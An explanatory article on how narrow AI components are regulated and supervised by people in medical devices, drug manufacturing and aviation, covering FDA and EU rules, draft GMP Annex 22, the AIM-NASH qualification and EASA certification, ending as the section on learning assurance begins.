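# Human-Supervised AI Components in Safety-Critical Regulated Processes

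## What is a human-supervised AI component?

A human-supervised AI component is a trained model that performs one defined task inside a larger system or process, while a person has the duty to notice its errors and the means to correct them. Such components read medical scans, inspect medicines on production lines and help to steer cars. The law required proof of safety in these fields long before machine learning arrived. The arrangement is a way to use a statistical technology, which inevitably makes some mistakes, in work where mistakes can injure people. It relies heavily on the person. How much protection that person adds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the component does and what the person can see and stop.

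### The component and the process around it

A regulated process is a sequence of steps whose tools, staff or outputs must meet legally enforceable safety requirements, such as breast-cancer screening, tablet manufacture or airline flight. An AI component performs or supports one step in such a process. The component is the model itself, not the product that a hospital or factory buys. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational list of terms from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an AI-enabled medical device as using one or more models to achieve its purpose. The device usually also includes ordinary software, a display and instructions. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, also distinguishes the model from the device. The distinction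 matters because a model with excellent test results can be part of a product that shows its output too late or to the wrong person.

Three examples give an idea of the range.

In breast screening, software gives each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) a suspicion score that sets its position on a radiologist's reading list. The radiologist reads the images and recalls some women for further tests. A low score may delay treatment of a cancer, and a high score may lead to a needless biopsy for a healthy woman.

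On a tablet production line, a camera photographs every tablet and a model labels each image "accept" or "reject". An air jet blows the rejects into a bin while an operator supervises the line. The model can make two kinds of error: accepting a broken tablet, which may give a patient the wrong dose, or rejecting a sound one, which wastes the tablet.

When an aircraft's planned airport closes, a model in the cockpit uses the aircraft's position, its fuel and the weather to propose another airport. The pilot decides where to divert and flies the aircraft there. If the pilot accepts a bad proposal, the aircraft could arrive at a runway that is too short or be left low on fuel.

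Only the tablet line's machine acts before a person has looked. The FDA glossary places products on a spectrum from assistive to autonomous, and a product can move along it without any change to the model. The mammogram software is assistive while a radiologist reads every image, but it would become autonomous if a clinic let it clear normal images on its own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would probably class the pilot's model as Level 1 AI, which enhances human capabilities, whereas Level 2 systems make decisions automatically under human oversight.

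### What the maker has to write down

Approval begins with the intended use, which defines the task, users, population and setting for which an authority approves the component. The statement of intended use is short, and every phrase limits how the component may be used. AdvaMed (2025), the American trade association for medical technology, lists the intended use of a product from the company Aidoc. The software aids in the detection and triage of acute pulmonary embolism, a sudden clot in the arteries of the lung, in CT angiography images, and it alerts radiologists to suspected cases. A hospital that ran it on another kind of scan, or let someone other than a radiologist act on the alerts, would be using it outside its intended use.

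A related concept is the operational design domain, the range of operating conditions in which a component's makers have designed it to work and shown that it does. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, gives the example of a driving system designed only for freeways in daylight and good weather. In aviation, the whole system and the component need separate domain descriptions, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops a method for this. The two domains can differ because an aircraft may fly to airports missing from the training data of the model advising its pilot.

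Medicines inspectors use a similar term, "input sample space", for nearly the same idea: the data a model will receive, with all their common and rare variations. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the European rules on good manufacturing practice, requires a factory to describe this space. (PIC/S is the scheme through which national medicines inspectorates align their rules.) For the tablet camera, the description would include every colour and coating, every lighting condition, and each type of defect by severity.

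A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a broken tablet in a packet. Engineers list the hazards and estimate the risk of each, which combines how often harm would occur and how severe it would be. They then add safeguards until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. A system that is safe in this sense still carries some risk, and the National Academies committee points out that the tolerable level depends on the context: a military aircraft may carry more risk than the same aircraft in commercial service.

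Two checks follow, verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification establishes whether the component meets its written specification. Validation establishes whether it does its intended job in its intended setting. A tablet model could pass verification but fail validation if it found every chip above one millimetre, as specified, in a factory whose real problem is hairline cracks. The term "validation" can also mislead, because machine-learning engineers use it for a stage of development in which they tune candidate models. The FDA generally avoids that usage because its regulations give the word a legal definition.

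Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it has authorised, that a product meets its safety requirements. Because the finding describes the product at one moment, regulators prefer a locked model, one whose parameters do not change during use. The FDA glossary adds the condition that the same input must always produce the same output. A text generator can give different answers to the same input even when its parameters are frozen, because it chooses words partly at random. The draft PIC/S annex therefore separately requires that models in critical uses be static and that they be deterministic.

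### What the person does

Human oversight is a person's ability and duty to notice, correct or stop an AI component's errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight has to be deliberate. An organisation must assign people to the role and train them for it. Success is measured by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough. The paper also describes oversight on several timescales. A radiologist who overrides a wrong finding protects one patient immediately. A safety officer who tracks the software's results over months protects future patients against drift, which is a change in inputs, users or setting that alters a component's performance after approval.

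The person closest to the outputs supervises in one of four ways. In case-by-case review, the person must accept or reject each output before it takes effect, as the pilot does with each proposed airport. In review of flagged outputs, the person checks only what the model has marked, and everything else passes unreviewed. A person who monitors and intervenes watches the process run and steps in when something looks wrong. A person who takes over on request may attend to other things until the system issues a request. The last two differ in the same way as Levels 2 and 3 on the scale of driving automation that the National Academies committee reproduces from the engineering body SAE. A Level 2 driver must stay engaged throughout, while a Level 3 driver can disengage but must be prepared to intervene when the car requests it.

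Which of these jobs the person does can matter as much as how good the model is. The tablet line shows why. Sensitivity is the share of defective tablets that the model rejects, and specificity is the share of sound tablets that it accepts. In an invented example, a batch of one million tablets contains 1,000 defective ones, and the model has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. It will reject 990 defective tablets and miss 10. It will also reject 4,995 sound ones, so the bin will hold 5,985 tablets, most of them sound.

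An operator who reviews every output can in principle catch all 10 missed tablets, but they are scattered among 994,015 accepted images. At one second per image, reviewing them takes about 276 hours, and a defect appears roughly once in every 100,000 images.

If the operator reviews only the rejected tablets, the work falls to less than two hours. This review saves money by recovering sound tablets that were wrongly rejected, but it cannot protect patients from the 10 missed tablets, because the operator never sees them. It can also add danger. An operator who mistakenly returns one in a hundred of the 990 correctly rejected tablets to the batch roughly doubles the number of defective tablets that reach patients.

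An operator who monitors the line might watch the reject rate. Suppose a lamp dims and sensitivity falls from 99 to 50 percent while specificity holds. Now 500 defective tablets get through instead of 10, yet the number of rejects drops only from 5,985 to 5,495, about 8 percent, because most of the rejected tablets were sound. The operator could easily take that for ordinary variation. Feeding known defective tablets past the camera every hour would expose the fault much sooner, so the choice of what to measure matters more here than how closely the operator watches.

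When an operator takes over only on request, supervision depends on the system issuing that request when it is needed. The draft PIC/S annex suggests that a model might label an image "undecided" when the confidence score is very low, and a run of such labels could stop the line and call the operator. This works if a new, glossier tablet coating lowers the scores, but if the model mislabels the glossy tablets with high scores, the operator is not called and is busy elsewhere.

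These cases assume that the operator judges each tablet independently, but people do not always do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may see a faint shadow but move on because the suspicion score is low. The model and supervisor can also err on the same cases without automation bias, because some cases are hard for both. A crack that a camera misses in poor light is also hard for a person to see in the same image. Errors that occur together more often than they would by chance are called dependent errors. They make a second check less useful, because a supervisor who fails on the same cases as the model catches few of its mistakes.

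### Why regulators prefer a bounded component

A safety analysis can only cover what analysts know about the system. The tablet model receives one kind of image and produces one of two labels, so it can fail in two ways, and an engineer can trace each failure to its effect on a patient or on the factory's costs. EASA similarly requires evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within its declared operational domain. A maker who cannot declare the function and domain cannot provide that evidence.

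Open-ended models such as GPT can generate content on almost any topic, which, as the National Academies committee observes, makes the conditions of their use harder to characterise for safety. The draft PIC/S annex excludes generative AI and large language models from critical manufacturing uses. Industry considers this scope too narrow, and the dispute is over how much a maker must be able to write down in advance. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, asked for the annex to set expectations for probabilistic and continuously learning models instead of excluding them, and the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the draft's position, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a notice of the agency's workshop in the summer of 2026.

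Even for a narrow model, though, the written boundary is less definite than it looks. Programmers build conventional software to a functional specification, but a learned component's specification is in effect its training data. The National Academies committee notes that this data will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Approval therefore rests on two assumptions that the paperwork alone cannot guarantee.

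One is that the component stays within its task. It can leave the task when its surroundings change, as when a veterans' hospital installs an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients. It can also have learned a different task from the start. The National Academies committee describes a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Engineers can add a detector that raises an alarm when inputs fall outside the domain, but the detector is often a learned model that makes its own errors. Its error rate is known only if the unusual inputs used in testing resemble those still to come, which the committee concedes nobody can check before deployment.

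The other assumption is that the surrounding system catches the component's errors, which are frequent by safety standards. According to the National Academies committee, an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety engineers expect critical subsystems to fail at rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a mislabelled photograph and a failed subsystem are different events, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Designers therefore set the model's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

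The case for an AI component's safety often depends partly on a person. The draft PIC/S annex foresees factories that test a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. In that case, the description of intended use must include the operator's responsibility, and the factory must monitor the operator's performance as it would in any manual process. Depending on the risk, the factory may also need to have every output reviewed. These conditions are sensible because the operator has become part of the evidence for safety. That evidence holds only if the operator can do the job, which, according to Gaube and colleagues, requires the right information in time, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act, and an intervention that is still feasible. Where those are missing, they warn, an organisation has created an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible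 for preventing harm but lacks the power to prevent it.

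## What must be shown before an AI component is used in medicine or drug manufacture?

A maker has to show that the component does its intended job safely. The applicable law determines how much evidence is needed and who examines it. In the United States, the FDA reviews software that scores mammograms before anyone may sell it. Software that suggests cholesterol drugs from a patient's records may reach hospitals without FDA review, on the assumption that a doctor can check its reasoning. A camera that inspects tablets in a drug factory usually needs no separate product approval, but the factory keeps validation records for an inspector to examine. In all of these cases, the authority's requirements depend partly on what it assumes about the person who will use the output.

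### The three FDA routes for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market.

Most products take the 510(k) route. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on sale, and shows that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ only if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker's data show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. For the mammogram software, the maker would typically run the finished model on stored mammograms from women whose diagnosis is known, and report its sensitivity and specificity. The maker would not usually have to follow patients to see whether they fared better.

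A product of low to moderate risk with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The maker must show that controls, such as specified tests and warnings on the label, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Viz.ai's software for alerting specialists to suspected strokes on CT scans took this route in 2018, and the FDA created a category for triage software.

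Premarket approval is for the highest-risk class of devices, which includes those that sustain life. The maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself, not just a comparison with an older product. This normally requires clinical trials.

An unsigned online guide, *FDA Guidance on AI in Medical Devices*, reports that 96 to 97 percent of AI clearances go through the 510(k) route, 2 to 3 percent through De Novo and less than 1 percent through premarket approval. The exact figures deserve caution, but most clearances clearly go through 510(k), so the usual test for an AI function is whether it resembles something the FDA has already accepted. This keeps modest improvements affordable, but it also lets new products inherit assumptions from earlier ones. If the FDA cleared the first triage product on the understanding that radiologists would still read every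 scan with care, later products can be cleared on the same understanding without anyone checking whether radiologists still do so.

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what an application should contain when a device includes AI. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency expects a clear account of the model's architecture, validation across representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring after sale. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker can also submit a change control plan, which lets it install the updates the plan covers without a new application.

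The FDA had not finalised the 2025 draft by July 2026, when its website still marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed the final version on the B-list, the device centre's lower-priority list, for the year ending 30 September 2026. Even a final version would be only a recommendation, but makers have good reason to follow the draft because it shows what reviewers are likely to ask.

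### When a doctor's review takes software out of device law

These routes apply only to software that the law counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets that exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January.

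Software must meet four criteria to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images, signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat, or patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. It must work from medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement, so software that advises patients remains a device. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

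For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give the doctor information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Critics of the previous version, from 2022, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA then revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Under the new text, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation,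 provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples show that a small change can bring a product back under its oversight.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours |
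| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The reasoning behind the fourth criterion works well for software whose steps a doctor could retrace. In one FDA example, the software matches a patient with kidney failure to a published treatment guideline and shows which of the guideline's criteria the patient meets. A kidney specialist can quickly spot a wrong match.

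A doctor's review works less well for a statistical model, because it can catch a wrong input but probably won't catch a fault in the model. Suppose software gives a patient an 18 percent risk of a heart attack within ten years. The maker states on the label that it trained the model on 200,000 patients and that the model performed well in women of her age. The doctor now knows that the model is usually about right. She can also see the inputs, so she will notice if the record lists a non-smoker as a smoker. But she can't tell whether the figure for this patient should have been 9 percent, because she can't redo the calculation and may have no better estimate of her own.

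The FDA divides the effects of automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt appeared. Warnings about dangerous drug combinations are among the functions that can fall outside medical device law. If such a warning fails to appear, the doctor has no recommendation to review, and a clear explanation of how the software works will not help unless she thinks to check the combination herself.

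The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also notes that automation bias increases under urgency. This is sensible, but the agency treats urgency as a feature of the medical decision, when it also depends on the clinic. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may have little more time to examine a cholesterol recommendation than an emergency doctor has to examine an alert.

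Under the criterion about images, software that analyzes a mammogram is always a device, even though a radiologist can look at the same image and judge it independently. A risk score that draws on a long medical record may be exempt, although it is much harder to check by eye. The exemption therefore depends on the type of input at least as much as on a doctor's ability to find mistakes. This can be defended on the grounds that image-analysis products have been under FDA review for many years, and that a full review of every reminder and order list would cost far more than it could save.

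The exemption from device law depends on what the maker intends and discloses. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but nobody has to show in advance that doctors using the software notice its errors. The Health Secretary can bring a software function back under device law, but only after notice and comment and a finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The exemption is therefore a tolerable way to separate reference tools from diagnostic ones, but it is weak evidence that any exempt tool is safe.

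### Europe: one device, two laws

European law makes no such exception for software whose output a doctor reviews. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or require surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The heart-risk software in the example above would be a regulated device in Europe whether or not the doctor could follow how it reached its result.

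The maker then goes through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The maker sets up a quality management system, compiles technical documentation, and writes a clinical evaluation, which gathers the evidence that the device performs as claimed in patients. For class IIa and above, this work must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated. The notified body audits the quality system, reviews technical documentation (for the lower of these classes, a sample of it), and issues a certificate. The maker can then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. No European agency approves ordinary devices as the FDA does.

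The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of requirements. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the listed safety laws, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The device regulation is one of these laws, and it requires a notified body to assess nearly all diagnostic software, so nearly all diagnostic AI is high-risk. Simple class I products that their makers certify alone are not high-risk. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so the maker does not need two certificates.

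Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that fits its risks and autonomy. The maker must build oversight measures into the product where feasible, or specify measures for the user to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias.

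Article 26 requires the user, such as a hospital, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The user must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and monitor the system's operation. If the user has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

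Together the articles come close to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for real oversight: timely information, skill, authority and a feasible intervention. The main gap is time, because neither article states how long a radiologist should have for each scan. A hospital could train its staff, give them authority to overrule the software, and then double their reading lists. The word "support" in Article 26 could arguably include enough time, but an authority or a court would have to read it that way. Article 14 also requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it, but it sets no minimum share of the model's errors that the overseer must catch.

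These duties do not yet apply to devices. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, a notified body assesses diagnostic AI under the device regulation alone, which has no article on human oversight and deals with the user mainly through its rules on risk management and usability.

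The overlap between the two laws may also shrink. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the device regulations, to move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead add suitable requirements to device law over time. If that proposal became law, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer directly bind device makers and hospitals, and protection would depend on the requirements added to device law.

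### Draft rules for the drug factory

The AI Act's product list does not include medicines, so a model that inspects tablets will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The rules on good manufacturing practice apply instead. Until now the closest fit has been Annex 11, on computerised systems, but it was last substantially updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes. The new draft Annex 22 would fill that gap. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, and the Commission opened the consultation on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

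Under the draft, a factory first describes the model's intended use and its input data. Someone who knows the process must write both descriptions and divide the data into subgroups where this makes sense, for instance by type of defect. The factory then chooses performance measures and sets acceptance criteria before testing begins. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so a factory replacing human inspectors has to know how many defects they were catching. Many factories may never have measured this.

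Subgroups matter because an average can hide a serious failure. In a hypothetical test, a model inspects 2,000 defective tablets, of which 20 have hairline cracks. It finds all 1,980 of the others but only 8 of the cracked ones. Its overall sensitivity is 99.4 percent (1,988 of 2,000), which would probably pass, but its sensitivity for hairline cracks is only 40 percent. If the cracked tablets are also the ones that crumble and deliver the wrong dose, the model often misses the defects that matter most to patients.

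The test data must represent the full range of inputs, be numerous enough to support the statistics, and be correctly labeled. The draft suggests using several experts or laboratory tests to verify the labels. The test data must also be independent, meaning that the developers have not used them to build the model. Under the draft, the factory should restrict access to the test data, log who has used them, and keep people who have seen them away from training the model. If the firm is too small for that, a person with access should work alongside a colleague without it. These precautions matter because a developer who sees which test tablets the model gets wrong can adjust the model until it passes, and the test result then no longer predicts performance on new tablets.

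The draft gives explainability a narrow role in testing. The system should record which features of an image led to each decision, for example with a heat map that colours the decisive pixels. Experts then review those features before the factory approves the test results. This could expose a model that rejects tablets because of a reflection on the conveyor belt. Under the American decision support guidance, the explanation goes to a busy doctor treating one patient, whereas a factory team can examine hundreds of explanations without time pressure and look for a pattern. Heat maps can still mislead, because they show which pixels influenced a decision but not how the model used them.

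In critical uses, the system should also log a confidence score for each output where appropriate, and the factory should consider setting a threshold for the "undecided" label. Once the model is in use, the factory must keep it under change control, check regularly for shifts in its performance and inputs, and keep records of the operator's review where the process relies on one.

There is still no final text. EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that the consultation had produced about 1,300 comments and that it expected publication by the end of the year. According to a guide from the software vendor Scilife, the inspectors plan to hand a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which is a step before publication. IntuitionLabs (2026), another vendor, confirmed in August that nothing had replaced the draft. A factory that installs a tablet camera today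 therefore still works under the general manufacturing rules and Annex 11, and can use the draft as a guide to what inspectors may soon expect.

### AIM-NASH: a qualified tool and its pathologist

AIM-NASH, which its maker PathAI now calls AIM-MASH, shows what regulators accept in practice. It scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat buildup in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Each biopsy gets four scores: fat (steatosis, 0 to 3), inflammation within the liver lobules (0 to 3), swollen liver cells (ballooning, 0 to 2), and scarring (fibrosis, 0 to 4). These scores determine who may enter a trial and whether the drug appears to work. An error can therefore harm other patients by helping an ineffective drug reach the market or keeping an effective one off it.

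Pathologists often disagree about the scores. In data that PathAI submitted to the EMA, pairs of pathologists agreed on the steatosis score for 70 percent of biopsies, the ballooning score for 56 percent, and the inflammation score for 45 percent. Trials therefore commonly use a panel in which two pathologists read each slide and a third settles disagreements.

The EMA's committee for human medicines accepted the tool in February 2025, for reasons given in EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The FDA (2025) qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, the first AI drug development tool to receive this status. Qualification lets a company use the tool in any MASH drug programme to support its application (pharmaphorum, *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*). PathAI (2025) obtained the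 qualification through the FDA's programme for biomarkers, which is separate from the device routes. Neither the EMA's decision nor the FDA's allows a hospital to use the tool to diagnose patients.

To build the tool, PathAI first trained neural networks to mark features such as fat droplets and scar tissue on digital slides, using 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. It then trained further networks to turn the marked slides into scores, using the judgements of ten expert pathologists as examples. Each expert had scoring habits, such as rating ballooning high, so the model estimated each one's bias during training and left it out of the final scores. PathAI then checked the tool on slides from trials not used in training and locked the model.

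The next study tested the locked model without a pathologist, on 607 biopsy samples from three other trials. The researchers used a panel's scores as the reference and compared how closely the tool and individual pathologists agreed with them. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

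| Feature | Tool and panel | Individual pathologists and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ballooning | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.63 |

PathAI had to show that the tool was at most 0.1 worse than individual pathologists. The tool met that test on all four features, but only narrowly for steatosis, where the lower bound of the confidence interval for the difference was −0.095. It was clearly better only on ballooning. Its value of 0.41 for inflammation is low, but the individual pathologists did no better. Any tool will have difficulty agreeing closely with a reference on which experts differ so much.

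The EMA also looked at whether the tool gives consistent scores. When the researchers ran it five times on the same digital images, the scores were identical. When they scanned the same glass slides at three sites, the scores matched in 85 to 91 percent of cases, and only agreement on ballooning was significantly above the 85 percent target. Because rescanning the same piece of liver can change its score, the EMA limited the tool to one scanner model, the Aperio AT2.

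A final study tested the tool as trials would use it, with a pathologist reviewing the output. According to the review article *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, the study included more than 1,400 biopsies and 13,000 independent reads from four trials. Pathologists with the tool were more accurate than pathologists alone on inflammation and ballooning, and no worse on steatosis and fibrosis. The review also mentions drug trials in which the tool found treatment effects that manual scoring had missed. In one such reanalysis, in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, patients who responded to treatment showed a larger change in a fine-grained fibrosis score than patients on placebo. A less noisy measure should reveal real effects more often, but this comparison is only modest evidence that the tool does so, because it was retrospective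 and the treated patients were responders.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials* reports that, under the FDA's decision, pathologists review the whole slide and the tool's output in each case, then accept or reject the scores. The EMA's opinion gives more detail. The pathologist first decides whether the sample is good enough to score and whether it shows any other disease. They then compare their own view of each feature with the tool's score. If the two differ by no more than one point, the pathologist accepts the tool's score. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's scores stand.

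A single point can matter a great deal, because trials often count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success, and many admit only patients who score at least one point on each of the other three features. The ballooning scale runs only from 0 to 2, so the pathologist and the tool differ by two points only when one gives a 0 and the other gives a 2. A pathologist who sees no ballooning must accept the tool's score of 1, even though that difference could decide whether a patient counts as cured.

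The rule is reasonable because most one-point differences between experts are noise, and letting a pathologist correct every one would bring back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. The tool's results without a pathologist support this for ballooning, where it matched the panel much better than individual pathologists did. For steatosis, the results slightly favor individual pathologists, so the rule may prevent some useful corrections.

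PathAI reported that the number of rejections had so far been negligible. The tool may rarely be far wrong, but there could also be few rejections because the rule ignores one-point differences, even if pathologists disagree with many scores, or because seeing the tool's score before they decide makes them more likely to accept it (automation bias). PathAI's monitoring plan tracks one-point as well as two-point differences, so it should provide more information, as long as pathologists record what they really think. The EMA also advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when the tool's scores replace the human scores on the rejected slides.

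The pathologist probably adds more protection before scoring starts. PathAI listed inputs that were absent from the model's development, including unfamiliar artefacts, tissue from other organs and slides with very little usable tissue. The EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. A trained person can notice that a slide holds the wrong tissue without relying on the model. But experts often disagree about one-point corrections to a ballooning score, and the approved procedure gives the pathologist almost no power to make them. The tool also replaces a panel of three with one pathologist and a model.

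## How can a learned component be certified in aircraft, machinery and vehicles?

Aviation regulators have traditionally looked harder at how the maker built the product, whereas medical regulators judge a model mostly by its test results. The makers of machines and cars follow standards similar to aviation's. Engineers write down what a system must do, then show that each part of the design serves a written requirement. They can't trace a trained model's design to requirements in this way because nobody writes its rules. Authorities therefore ask for evidence about the data and training, and keep learned components out of functions whose failure would kill people. They also rely on safeguards around the component, including simple conventional software and an attentive person.

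### Severity sets the amount of proof

Aircraft engineers first list each function and ask what would happen if it failed. The worst credible effect determines the development assurance level (DAL). The levels for large aeroplanes are listed below, with the number of objectives that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets for each.

| Level | Effect of the failure | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour | Software objectives |
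|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

The probabilities apply to the failure as a whole, and engineers calculate them mainly from how often hardware breaks. Software does not wear out, and aviation assigns no reliability figure to it, as EASA explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Instead, aviation treats a disciplined development process as adequate evidence that few dangerous errors remain.

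A learned component makes errors at a measurable rate even when the maker has built it exactly as planned. Where the safety analysis is quantitative, the concept paper therefore requires a cautious estimate, based on test results, of how often the model will fail. One example is the model that proposes an alternative airport when the planned one closes. If an aircraft diverts once in every 1,000 flight hours and the model proposes an unsuitable airport in one of every 1,000 diversions, the failure occurs once in a million flight hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one.

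Whether the failure counts as major or hazardous depends largely on what the analysts assume about the pilot. If they assume that the pilot will notice a short runway and choose another airport, a bad proposal takes up some time and attention. Without that assumption, it could kill people. EASA says it will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first, so the assumption can determine whether the maker may seek approval at all. Such assumptions can be badly wrong even for conventional software, as when Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond quickly.

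### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained model

Under DO-178C, engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can turn it into code. They must record which code implements each requirement and which requirement justifies each piece of code. They then measure how much of the code their tests execute. Suppose one line rejects any airport where the aircraft would land with too little fuel. If fuel is ample in every test, that line never runs, and the coverage report marks it as unexecuted.

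Neither check works for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, which makes coverage useless as a measure of how thorough the tests were.

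DO-178C still works for the program that carries out the network's multiplications and manages its memory, and EASA expects makers to keep using it for this. It can show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network's weights produce good advice.

### EASA's six levels of authority

EASA also classifies learned systems by how the system and the person divide authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. This scale is independent of severity.

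| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, and the person can check every decision | Full | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, and the person can step in at any time | Partial | Shares tasks with a single pilot as a virtual co-pilot |
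| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person can override it after an alert | Limited | Flies a fleet of drones under one operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | Operates with nobody involved |

The diversion model would be at Level 1B. A system keeps the same level throughout its life, based on its full capabilities, and a maker who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one. EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, for which EASA considers that the existing accountability rules still work.

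The scale records a person's formal authority, which may be more than the person can use. In the landing example, the system decides whether to continue when the aircraft reaches a set height. An aircraft at 200 feet, descending at 700 feet per minute, is about 17 seconds from the ground. The pilot has full authority to reject the decision, but only a few of those seconds to do so safely.

### Learning assurance, step by step

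EASA replaces the broken chain with learning assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the maker has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well on new data. The steps below apply learning assurance to the diversion model.

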